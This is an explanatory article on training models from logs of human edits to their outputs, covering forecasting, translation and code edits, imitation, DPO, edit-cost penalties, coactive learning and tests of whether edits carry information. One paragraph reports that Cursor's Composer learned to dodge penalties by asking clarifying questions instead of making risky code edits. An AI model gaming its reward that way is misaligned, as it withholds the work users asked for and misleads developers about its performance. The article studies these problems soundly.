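# Training on logs of human edits to model outputs, and what the edits encode

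## What an edit log records and what an edit can mean

An edit log records how people changed a computer system's output before using it. A planner may raise or lower a forecasting program's sales figures (called an adjustment), a translator may correct a translation engine's sentences (called post-editing), or somebody may rewrite an assistant's code or prose. Developers train systems on these logs, treating the changed version as what the system should have produced. Whether it is a good training example depends on why the person made the change, which the log seldom records.

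*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) represents each case in the log as a context *x*, a draft *y* and an edited version *y′*. The context is the information the system was given, such as past sales or the English source sentence. The draft is the system's output, and *y′* is the version after the person has edited it. When the person changes nothing, *y′* equals *y*, and the case is called an "empty edit". This convention keeps untouched drafts in the log, so a system can learn from them too. Edit cost measures how much the person changed and is zero for an empty edit.

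| | Context *x* | Draft *y* | Final version *y′* | Edit cost | Empty edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecast | Past sales of a product | 600 units | 650 units | 50 units | The planner leaves 600 |
| Translated sentence | An English sentence with "pitch" in the business sense | A German sentence with the word for tar | The same sentence with the business word | One word replaced | The translator leaves the sentence |
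| Code change | A list of *n* prices to add up | A loop over `range(1, n)`, which skips the first price | A loop over `range(n)` | Three characters deleted | The programmer accepts the loop |

The sales figures come from an illustration in Fildes and Goodwin's *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), a study of four British supply-chain companies. The mistaken "pitch" is simplified from *LangMark* (2025), a dataset of 206,983 machine-translated segments with corrections by professional linguists. The code is an invented example.

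A common measure of how much a text has been edited is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns *y* into *y′*. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, count it in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Translation researchers use a related measure, the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), which divides the number of edits by the length of the text and counts a moved phrase as one edit.

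Misra and colleagues make a strong assumption when they treat edit cost as a measure of how deficient the draft was. Deleting "not" is a one-word edit that can reverse a medical instruction, while turning a correct paragraph into bullet points may change every line. Edit cost also depends on who is editing. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups correct French machine translations of research abstracts. Translators and linguists averaged an HTER of 8.0, and specialists in the abstracts' field averaged more than ten points higher. The groups mostly worked on different abstracts, which may explain some of the gap, but the specialists edited the output of all three translation systems more heavily.

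The three parts of the record do not include the outcome, which is what turned out to be true, known independently of the editor. In Fildes and Goodwin's illustration, the product went on to sell 580 units, so the planner's change from 600 to 650 was in the wrong direction, but nobody could work that out from *x*, *y* and *y′* alone. For the loop, a test on a list with a known total would show whether the edit was right, but translation rarely has such a decisive test.

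### Why developers train on edits

People produce edits in the course of their ordinary work. *Forecasting* (2020), a review, reports that adjusting a statistical forecast is the most common form of judgmental forecasting. In the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied, planners adjusted 75% of the forecasts on average. Clinicians now correct machine-drafted notes before signing them, and *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) drew on 30,000 patient encounters from one product that drafts such notes.

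Coding tools produce the largest volumes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the code editor company Cursor, describes collecting billions of tokens of user interactions in each training cycle and turning users' responses into rewards. Cursor can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April 2026 the company would train on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. The data includes outputs that the user "accepted or modified".

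The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a language model on people's judgments. Developers pay annotators to compare outputs, and then check the annotators' work. Users edit outputs without pay because they need the result. Misra and colleagues argue that this need also makes the edits reasonably good. That is partly right, since someone about to send an email has good reason to fix anything embarrassing in it. But users edit to suit their own task, which doesn't always make the output more accurate. For example, a planner who will be blamed for empty shelves has a reason to raise a demand forecast even if it was already accurate.

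The companies' own evidence that such data help has a related limitation. GitHub reports higher acceptance rates after training on the interactions of Microsoft employees, and Jackson and colleagues report a 2.28% rise in a measure of whether the model's edits persist in the user's code. Both results measure how often people keep what the system wrote, which is close to counting empty edits, and neither directly tests whether the code works.

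### How an edit differs from other feedback

Comparisons dominate the field to the point where people often use "RLHF" to mean learning from pairwise preferences and nothing else, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe. There are other kinds. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define four that matter here:

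- A rating attaches a number to one output, for instance 7 out of 10.
- A comparison ranks one output against another, or calls them equal.
- A demonstration is an example of good behaviour that a person supplies independently of any particular output of the system.
- A correction starts from an existing, imperfect attempt and improves it.

An edit is closest to a correction. It is more specific than a rating or a comparison because it shows what the person changed and what they replaced it with. It is also less free than a demonstration. The linguists who edited translations for *LangMark* had instructions to use as much of the machine's output as possible, so their final versions are acceptable translations that stay near the draft and may well differ from what they would have written from scratch. People who adjust numbers can also stay close to the value they were given. *Algorithmic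 Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reviews experiments on anchoring, the tendency to start from a salient value and move too little from it, though in one of those experiments people moved too far from a statistical forecast.

The formal definition of a correction requires the new version to be better than the old one. In their simulations, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues ensured this by keeping only the corrections that scored higher than the original. A log of real edits hasn't been filtered this way, so the change from 600 to 650 appears in it just as an improvement would.

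Misra and colleagues point out that a single record can provide several kinds of feedback. A developer can treat the edited text *y′* as a demonstration, treat the pair as a comparison in which *y′* is preferred to the model's output *y*, or treat the edit cost as a penalty on *y*.

### Why people change a draft

The simplest reason for an edit is that the draft was wrong and the system had what it needed to avoid the error. The German "tar" is one example, and another is a Spanish draft in *LangMark* that turned a company's "our people" into something like "our nation". In a hospital, the clinician may restore a detail from the earlier notes that the model left out of its summary.

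Sometimes the editor has information that the system lacks. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example from 1954, which Feddersen retells, a statistical model predicts whether a person will go to the cinema, and anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg can safely overrule it. In sales forecasting, the missing information is more likely to be a promotion next month or a supply shortage. Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of the edited clinical notes in their data contain at least one change that the model's inputs do not support, such as a recent laboratory result. Their category also includes changes based on the clinician's own judgment and preferences, so the share of notes with new facts may be lower.

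Other edits come from habit or house style. Gao and colleagues describe a user who turns a usable summary into bullet points. Clinicians differ in the abbreviations they use and the order in which they list a patient's problems. The *LangMark* linguists had to follow style guides, glossaries and lists of terms to leave untranslated. Edits that follow a client's glossary look much like edits that reflect a doctor's preference for bullet points in a log, although the glossary is a requirement of the job and the doctor on the next shift may not share the preference.

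An editor may also have a different goal. At the retailer in Fildes and Goodwin's study, the software might forecast demand of 500 units and the planners would raise it to 550, because they reasonably wanted enough stock to cover all but the most extreme demand. But they still called the 550 a forecast, and a system trained on it would treat a stock level as an estimate of sales. Feddersen also lists cases where departments push forecasts up or down to suit themselves, such as sandbagging, where someone lowers a forecast so that the target is easier to beat.

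Some people also edit to show that they are doing their job. Fildes and Goodwin found that many adjustments to forecasts were so small that the planners seemed to be leaving a "calling card". Feddersen also writes in a review that an adjustment can signal that a manager has looked at the forecast and approved it.

A single edit can combine several of these causes. The retailer's planners, for example, adjusted one number for both promotions and stock levels. It may be possible to separate the causes in longer texts. Jeong and colleagues try this by splitting each edited note into "atomic edits", the smallest changes with a single intention. They had to use a language model to guess the intention, since a pair of texts does not contain it. The obvious remedy is to ask people to write down their reasons. In a survey reported by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they did this, but none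 of the companies the two researchers observed did it effectively.

### Why people leave a draft alone

An empty edit may mean that the draft was right or that nobody checked it. The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts every week and adjusted about 8% of them. Even if each forecaster spent a 40-hour week on nothing else, they would have about 22 seconds per forecast, so the other 92% can't safely be counted as approved. Fatigue has a similar effect. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts that come up early and accept the later ones with little scrutiny. This is plausible, but it is one person's anecdote.

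People can also read a draft and miss the error. Minder and colleagues suggest that translators may have edited more lightly because they lacked the technical knowledge to see what was wrong, or because translators learn to make only necessary changes. Similarly, an editor may see a flaw and decide that fixing it is not worth the time, which is usually why a clumsy phrase survives in an internal email. All of these cases look the same in the log, where *y′* equals *y* and the edit cost is zero.

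### What a system can learn from the log

A system that trains on such a log may learn to predict the outcome, such as what sales will be or which code works. It may learn to imitate the editor, reproducing what a particular planner or clinician would have entered. Or it may learn to avoid edits by producing whatever people leave unchanged.

The three aims often lead to the same forecast. Suppose a planner sees a promotion in the calendar and raises a forecast from 600 to 900, and the shops then sell 900. If the calendar is part of the context, a system that learns to forecast 900 in such cases is more accurate, agrees with the planner and saves the planner an edit. In the earlier case, with a draft of 600, a final version of 650 and sales of 580, the aims lead to different forecasts. Learning the outcome lowers the forecast, while learning the editor raises it to 650. Learning to avoid edits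 also raises it, to 650 or any figure close enough for the planner to accept, but provides no training signal for improving forecasts that the planner never checks.

How often the three diverge has to be measured, and it probably varies a good deal between fields. Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, examined around 147,000 demand forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved bias and accuracy for only about half of the products. A system that faithfully copied those planners would also copy many changes that did not help.

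Gao and colleagues and Misra and colleagues both explicitly design their systems to minimize how much users edit their outputs over a series of tasks, a goal that may be riskier than it looks. A related goal went wrong when Cursor trained Composer, whose reward depended partly on the code edits it made. Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The share of responses in which it edited any code fell, and the team had to change the reward to stop the decline.

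## Four ways to train on edits and what each one rewards

The same log of edits can produce quite different systems, depending on the method. One method trains the model on the edited version, another on the comparison between the draft and the edited version, and a third on how much the editor changed. A fourth leaves the model as it is and gives it a written description of what the editor seems to like.

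In an invented forecasting example, shops are going to sell 100 units of a product, and the system's draft forecast is also 100. The planner wants 110 and changes the draft to match, but wouldn't bother to correct a draft between 105 and 115.

### Imitation

Imitation, also known as supervised fine-tuning, treats the edited version as the right answer. Write π(*y′* | *x*) for the probability that the model produces *y′* when given the context *x*. Training then adjusts the model to maximize the average log-probability of the edited versions over the *n* cases in the log:

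$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(y'_i\mid x_i)$$

The draft *y* doesn't appear in this formula, so a word the editor typed counts the same as a word the editor left in place, perhaps without reading it.

In the example, imitation trains the model to output 110. If the system sometimes drafts 106, the planner leaves it alone, and 106 becomes a training target too. This is a bigger problem with text. If someone fixes only the worst sentence of a bad email, the email is still mostly bad, and imitation trains the model to reproduce all of it.

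Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, trained on both a model's drafts of clinical notes and the versions corrected by doctors and scribes. Their method, SALT, lines up the two versions and sorts the words into kept, added and deleted. Training raises the probability of the kept and added words. It lowers the probability *p* of each deleted word with a penalty of −log(1 − *p*), which grows as *p* rises. When "patient takes one aspirin daily" becomes "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", training makes "takes", "one" and "daily" less likely in that context. The training set had only 1,279 edited summaries, from the notes of seven physicians.

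### Preference learning

Preference learning makes a weaker claim, which is only that *y′* is better than *y*. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs without building a separate reward model. For each pair it maximizes

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

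Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first fraction measures how much more likely the edited version has become since training began, and the second does the same for the draft. Training rewards the model for increasing the first fraction more than the second. The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to π_ref.

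In the example, preference learning ranks 110 above 100. The pair contains no information about 120 or about whether 110 is good in absolute terms.

An empty edit, where *y′* equals *y*, produces no training signal because the two fractions are identical and their difference is always zero. Imitation, by contrast, trains the model to repeat every draft that people left unchanged.

DPO can also go wrong when the two versions are nearly the same, as they often are in edit logs. The formula depends only on the difference between the two terms, so the model can satisfy it by making both versions less likely, as long as the draft's probability falls further. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) saw training collapse when they used DPO on pairs that differed by one small revision, and had to switch to a variant designed for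 similar pairs. Yao and colleagues report that SALT beat DPO on their clinical edits.

With a suitable loss, though, revision pairs can work very well. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to mark the passages they disliked in 277 responses and had the model rewrite those passages. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model in several ways and had people compare the results, which gave each version an Elo score (the rating system used in chess, where higher is better):

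| Training data | Elo score from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1383 |
| Imitation of the final rewrites | 1377 |
| Ordinary comparisons of two responses | 1465 |
| Original response against final rewrite | 1612 |
| Each revision against the version before it | 1634 |

Training the model to prefer the rewrites to the originals helped a lot, but training it to imitate the rewrites achieved nothing. The gap between the last two rows is too small to mean much. The annotators only marked passages and the model rewrote them, so the data is quite different from a log of people's own edits. CH-Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody checked that every revision was an improvement. A half-revised response can be worse than the original if its parts no longer fit together.

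### Penalizing the expected edit cost

Another approach uses only the size of the edit. The developer first trains a cost model *f* to predict, from the context and the draft, how much the user will change. It does this by minimizing the squared error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i,y_i)-c_i\bigr)^2$$

where *c* is the edit cost in the log. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to produce outputs with a low predicted cost, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

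$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[f(x,y)]+\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new system's output probabilities have moved from the original model's.

The cost model may be badly wrong about outputs unlike any in the log, and reinforcement learning tends to find such outputs. Misra and colleagues therefore analyze a pessimistic version, which uses the highest cost predicted by any model consistent with the log. They call it computationally impractical in general and did not run it. Cursor's training on live user reactions, described earlier, is a related method that is in use.

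If *c*(*x*, *y*) is the true expected edit cost, the best possible system under this objective is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

In other words, it starts from the original model's probabilities and marks down each output according to how much people would edit it.

In the example, the planner accepts any number from 105 to 115 without editing it, so within that range only the original model's probabilities matter. If they are centred on 100 and β is small, the system outputs 105, the nearest number the planner will accept. This error is smaller than the one imitation makes, but only because the planner is tolerant. If the planner accepted nothing below 109, the system would output 109.

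A better measure of editing effort would fix some problems with this method. *MindCopilot* (2026) proposes a "knowledge-aware" edit distance, meant to capture the work of fixing facts and meaning as well as wording. On a set of writing logs, it tracked the time people spent editing more closely than the other measures tested. But if a planner spends a long time changing a right number to a wrong one, the right number would still get a high edit distance.

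### Writing down what the editor wants

The other methods change the model's weights, but Gao and colleagues left the weights frozen and put a written description of the user's preferences in the prompt. They argued that fine-tuning a separate model for each of millions of users would be too expensive and could invalidate the safety testing done before release. The user can also read and correct the description.

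Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a hidden preference drives all of a user's edits in a given context, and that a short phrase such as "bullet points, brief" can describe it. The algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. When a new task arrives, it finds the most similar past tasks and retrieves the preferences it inferred from them.
2. A language model merges these into one description, which goes into the prompt for the new draft.
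3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edit is larger than a set threshold, the language model writes a new description that explains the change. If the edit is small or empty, CIPHER keeps the description it used.
5. It stores the description with the task for future use.

Gao and colleagues tested this over 200 rounds with GPT-4 playing the user. CIPHER reduced total edit distance by 31% for document summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. They also had three people edit a small sample of summaries. Total edit distance averaged 211 for CIPHER's summaries and 98 for summaries written with the true preference in the prompt. But the researchers had told these people which preference to apply, so they could not tell from this test whether real users have preferences of this kind.

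Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, improved on CIPHER by 33% with a method called PROSE. PROSE revises its description of the user's preferences until the model's writing matches the user's, then drops any part that the user's other samples don't support. They also found several faults in the PRELUDE test. A draft that meets 65% of the user's preferences can go unedited, and so score as well as one that meets all of them. The draft also influences what the user writes. Their own test therefore has the user and the system write separately, so PROSE learns from demonstrations instead of edits.

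The bigger problem may be the simulated users. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people. In the simulation, the methods that learned from edits beat the baseline after a single edit. With people, putting past edits in the prompt brought no significant improvement. Keeping a running list of inferred preferences appeared to help, but everyone in that group seemed to be simply cutting sentences, and the researchers did not trust the result. In one case the model correctly recorded that the user had shortened the summary a lot, but kept writing long ones. The study suggests that simulated users edit more thoroughly and consistently than people, which makes their preferences easier to infer. It doesn't refute Gao and colleagues, because the groups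 had only 8 to 13 people each and the methods were simpler than CIPHER.

A more recent system, *TellOnce* (2026), turns users' corrections of an AI agent into written rules, each with a stated scope, and reuses them in later tasks without retraining the model. The corrections are remarks in conversation, such as an instruction to clean up temporary files, and are easier to interpret than edits to a text. The system's tests also used simulated users.

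For the planner in the example, a good description would be "prefers forecasts about 10% above the statistical estimate". A system that follows it will still forecast 110. But a manager could read the description and ask whether the extra 10% belongs in a forecast, which is much harder to do with a change in a model's weights.

### Which method works best, and for what kind of editor

Misra and colleagues compared imitation, preference learning and edit-cost training mathematically. In their setup the system first learns from a fixed log and then serves users for a limited number of rounds, and its score is the total edit cost in those rounds. Their results for preference learning depend on an assumption about how people edit, which they call the balance equation:

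$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi^{*}(y'\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) is the probability that a user who receives *y* will turn it into *y′*, and π\* is the best system as defined above. If the best system would write version B three times as often as version A, then users who receive A must change it to B three times as often as users who receive B change it to A. Misra and colleagues also assume that the user has at least a minimum chance γ of turning any draft into the best response.

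The planner in the example breaks both assumptions. They always change 100 to 110, never change 110 to 100, and always leave a draft of 106 unchanged. The equation describes a noisier editor, who sometimes makes a good draft worse. It also makes people's edits depend on the model writing the drafts, because π\* depends on that model's probabilities. It's hard to see why real editors would behave like this, though a theory can still make useful predictions when its assumptions are only roughly true.

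Under these assumptions, one round of editing closes at least a fraction γ of the distance between the drafts and the best system. Imitation learning learns to reproduce drafts that have been through one round, so if γ is 0.2, up to 80% of the original distance may remain, however long the log is. With enough data, preference learning can get as close to the best system as desired, provided that the log covers the relevant outputs well. Edit-cost training works without the balance equation, but it requires the original model to produce good outputs reasonably often and the cost to follow a simple pattern.

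Misra and colleagues tested this on Gao and colleagues' two writing tasks, with one language model writing drafts and another acting as the user. A "strong" user edited each draft to meet every item on a list of preferences, and a "weak" user dealt with only some of them. The logs held 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails. Every system then faced a strong user for 200 rounds, whichever kind of user had produced its log. Besides imitation and DPO, the researchers tried adding the two objectives together. They also tried a bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial which of several options works best. In each round the bandit picks the trained model with the lowest value of

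$$\text{average edit cost so far}-a\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

where *t* is the round, *N* is the number of times it has used that model and *a* is a constant. The second term gives rarely used models another chance.

The table gives the average edit distance as a share of the draft's length, so lower is better. "Worst gap" is how far a method fell behind the best one in its worst setting.

| Method | Summaries, strong user's log | Summaries, weak user's log | Emails, strong user's log | Emails, weak user's log | Worst gap |
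|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Both objectives added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

The results support the prediction about imitation. On summaries, imitation helped a lot with the strong user's log and hardly at all with the weak user's. DPO did better than imitation with both weak logs, but with the strong user's summary log it did worse than no training. One reason may be that the DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions.

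Misra and colleagues favour the bandit because it had the smallest worst gap. Adding the objectives came within 0.003 of it, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs, and gave better results in three of the four settings. The combined objective seems a more important finding than the bandit. All of these users were simulated, so Gröner and Chiou's warning applies too.

The more basic limitation is that the theory defines the best system, π\*, as the one people edit least, allowing for the pull toward the original model. The formula doesn't include the outcome. If users correct factual errors, the best system will be accurate, because errors will lead to edits. If they don't, the best system need not be accurate. The bandit has the same limitation. Given one model that forecasts 100 and another that forecasts 110, it will soon settle on 110 because people edit that forecast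 less.

### A weaker assumption: the edit only has to help

Coactive learning is an older theory that asks less of the editor. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, proposed it for cases where people improve a result without making it perfect, as when someone fixes a few phrases in a machine translation. Let *U* be the usefulness of an output and *y*\* the best possible output. Their condition is

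$$U(x,y')-U(x,y)\;\ge\;\alpha\,\bigl[U(x,y^{*})-U(x,y)\bigr]-\xi$$

With α = 0.2, each edit should close at least a fifth of the gap between the draft and the best output. The slack ξ measures how far an edit falls short of that, and it is large when the edit makes the draft worse.

The learning algorithm is simple. It describes each output by a list of numerical features φ, scores the output with a list of weights *w*, and presents the output with the highest score. After an edit it adds φ(*x*, *y′*) − φ(*x*, *y*) to the weights, so whatever the editor added will score higher next time. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that after *T* rounds the average shortfall from the best output, known as the regret, is at most

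$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t+\frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where *R* limits the size of the features and *w*\* is the true set of weights. The second term halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples, and they showed that no algorithm can improve on that rate in general. Weak edits (a small α) slow the learning down without stopping it. The first term shrinks only if edits stop falling short.

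Shivaswamy and Joachims checked the assumption against an independent standard, which is rare in this field. They took records of 16 students' Google searches and moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list. Five other people judged how relevant the results were. The new ranking was better by their judgments for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Edit logs need the same kind of check, although this study used clicks.

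*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extended the bound beyond linear scores and built a version for language models that uses DPO. The system samples several responses, presents the one it scores highest and trains on the user's improved version. On three standard tasks, with models of up to 13 billion parameters, it learned faster than ordinary training on comparisons between two of the model's own outputs, even when the feedback was weak or noisy. One reason is that an edit can introduce something the model would rarely produce on its own.

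The planner's log fits this theory exactly if *U* is the planner's satisfaction. The edit from 100 to 110 reaches the best possible output, so α is 1 and the slack is zero. Suppose instead that *U* is accuracy, measured as minus the forecast error. Once the system forecasts 110, it is 10 units from the best output and the planner does not close the gap, so the slack is 10α in every round. Dividing by α gives 10, so the first term of the bound approaches 10 and stays near it however long the log becomes.

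### After the edits stop

At that point the log contains only empty edits, while every forecast is 10% too high. Imitation trains the system to keep producing 110. Preference learning gets no signal. The measured edit cost is zero, which is a perfect score on the developer's own measure, and CIPHER keeps the description it already has.

The system receives the actual sales of 100 as part of the context for its next forecast. But the training target is still the planner's number, so it learns to forecast recent sales plus 10%. To learn to forecast 100, it needs actual sales as its training target.

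### Edited responses in general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose assistants also train on edits, but they mostly pay people to make them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's annotators compared two responses and could then improve the better one by editing it or telling the model what to fix. Some examples therefore have three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Meta used its preference data to train a reward model and for DPO. It also modified the DPO objective to keep the probability of the chosen responses from falling, the problem described above.

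In *HelpSteer3*, NVIDIA released a larger set of edits, covering 14,461 responses (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Annotators wrote feedback on each response, and other annotators edited the response to follow it. Early on, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average, probably because deleting is easier than writing, while edits that followed the feedback barely changed the length. NVIDIA had these tasks redone and kept the bad edits as examples of what to avoid. It could identify the bad edits only because it had feedback to compare them with, which ordinary edit logs don't include.

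Wang and colleagues also found a weakness of imitation when they trained a model to produce the edited version from a draft and feedback. In a substantial fraction of cases, the model returned the draft unchanged. Human editors keep most of the words, so a model that copies everything gets most of the words right. The team added unchanged copies to the bad examples and trained the model to prefer real edits.

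### When the editor's habit is the right thing to learn

For a personal writing assistant, the user's taste is usually the correct target. If someone always removes exclamation marks and signs off with just their initials, no outside fact could show them to be wrong. Imitating the editor and avoiding edits are both reasonable goals here, and light editing is good evidence of success.

This depends on the log coming from the person who will use the output. Misra and colleagues allow for logs from one user or from many, but a model trained on a pooled log can learn only what the editors have in common, plus an average of their quirks. It also depends on the context. Gao and colleagues' simulated user preferred informal emails to friends and structured reports to superiors, and methods that learned a single preference for everything did badly. On the summaries, their outputs needed more editing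 than those of a system that had learned nothing.

Even a personal assistant makes claims that can be false. Suppose the same user changes "sales rose 4.6%" to "sales rose 6%" in every monthly report. The assistant should learn the initials but not the new figure, yet all four methods treat both changes as things the user wants.

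## Whether an edit adds information the model lacked

An edit is informative if it helps to predict the outcome beyond what the system's own inputs already allow. Write *z* for the outcome, and keep *x* for the inputs, *y* for the draft and *y′* for the edited version. A planner's edits are uninformative when

$$z \perp y' \mid x$$

In words, learning *y′* doesn't change the probabilities of *z* for anyone who already knows *x*. The definition applies only to a body of edits, because a planner who guesses will sometimes get a single edit right.

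Suppose a system forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products with identical histories. The planner knows that one of them is about to go on promotion, which isn't in the system's inputs, and raises that product's forecast to 140. The promoted product then sells 110 and the other sells 100. The edit made the forecast worse, because it was 30 units too high instead of 10 too low. But if this happens regularly, the planner's edits are still informative, because anyone who sees a forecast raised to 140 can correctly predict sales of 110.

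An edit can also improve a forecast without adding information the system lacked. If the promotion is in the system's inputs and the system doesn't account for it, the planner's correction is useful, but a better system could have made it from the same inputs.

An informative edit depends on something outside *x*, so a system that receives only *x* can't learn when to make it. If the system is trained on a log of many such pairs to imitate the planner by minimizing squared error, it will forecast 120 for both products, the average of 100 and 140, although average sales are only 105. To use what the planner knows, the developer has to add promotions to the inputs or let the planner keep editing.

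### Testing for information

Sales forecasting is the best place to look for informative edits because the actual sales arrive later, whatever the planner and the system expected. The simplest test is a regression of the outcome on the draft and the adjustment:

$$z = b_1\,y + b_2\,(y'-y) + \text{error}$$

The regression finds the weights that best fit past cases. If *b*₁ is close to 1, the weight on the adjustment, *b*₂, has a simple meaning:

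- A weight of 1 means that adjustments are about the right size. When the planner adds 50 units, sales tend to be 50 units above the system's forecast.
- A weight between 0 and 1 means that adjustments are useful but too large. In the promotion example the planner adds 40 units and sales rise by 10, so the weight is 0.25.
- A weight of 0 means that the adjustment adds nothing to the draft, and a forecaster could ignore it.

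A weight above 1 would mean that planners are too timid, and a negative one that they tend to move forecasts the wrong way.

This test compares the edit only with the draft, not with everything in *x*, so a planner who uses the inputs better than the system does will get a positive weight without knowing anything extra. Adding other inputs to the regression, such as last month's sales, partly fixes this.

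Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, proposed a test that follows the definition more closely:

1. Find pairs of cases whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Measure the total error of the expert's predictions over all the pairs.
3. For each pair, flip a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions, then measure the total error again.
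4. Repeat step 3 many times and count how often the shuffled predictions beat the real ones, settling ties at random.

If the expert uses only *x*, it shouldn't matter which prediction goes with which case, and the shuffled predictions will often do just as well. If they almost never do, the expert probably knows something that isn't in *x*. In the promotion example, the planner's two forecasts have a total error of 30 units, and swapping them raises it to 50. The unedited drafts would have had a total error of 10. The test can therefore detect the planner's information even though the edits make the forecasts less accurate.

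Alur and colleagues ran this test on data from 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. The inputs were the nine characteristics used to calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. The doctor's decision to admit the patient or send them home was treated as the prediction. The test works the same way even though the doctors weren't editing the score.

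The doctors were right in only 55% of cases. They admitted 86% of the patients, though only about 42% turned out to need it. Admitting only the patients who scored above 7 would have been right in 79% of cases, although it would have sent home about a quarter of the patients who needed care. Yet the doctors were using information that the score lacked. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the two decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. For example, a doctor can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

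The swapping test needs cases with nearly the same inputs, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't scale well when each case has many inputs. This makes it hard to use on translations or code, where two cases rarely have the same context.

The test also doesn't account for the expert's decision changing the outcome. This can happen even in forecasting, since a planner who raises a forecast may lead shops to stock more, which lets them sell more. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose job is to change what happens to students. Advisers' help can be well targeted only if their actions help to predict students' results beyond the administrative data, but passing this test doesn't prove that the help was well targeted.

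### Planners at four companies

The most detailed evidence comes from *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), which covers about 66,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies, three of them manufacturers and one a retailer. Planners adjusted 19% of all forecasts. They adjusted 61% to 92% at the manufacturers, and 8% and 14% in two product groups at the retailer.

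The 75% average in Fildes and Goodwin's magazine summary seems to leave out the retailer. The three manufacturers average 72% if each counts equally, and no average that includes the retailer comes close to 75%. The overall share is so low because the retailer supplied 84% of the forecasts.

The table covers only the forecasts that planners changed. Errors are percentages of actual sales, and "repeating the last sales figure" means using the previous month's or week's sales as the forecast.

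| | Manufacturers, raised | Manufacturers, lowered | Retailer, raised | Retailer, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 4,013 | 3,392 | 3,049 | 2,409 |
| Average error of the draft | 29.1% | 46.9% | 32.1% | 40.9% |
| Average error after adjustment | 39.6% | 26.6% | 64.9% | 28.5% |
| Median error of the draft | 20.2% | 20.7% | 21.2% | 25.0% |
| Median error after adjustment | 17.6% | 15.7% | 43.2% | 20.9% |
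| Average error from repeating the last sales figure | 39.8% | 41.4% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| Adjustments in the wrong direction | 34.4% | 28.3% | 50.6% | 20.5% |
| Weight on the adjustment in a regression | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

At the manufacturers, adjustments cut the average error by a modest 3.6 percentage points, because a large loss from raising forecasts partly offset a large improvement from lowering them. In more than a third of the upward adjustments, sales came in below the system's original forecast, so the forecast should have been lowered instead.

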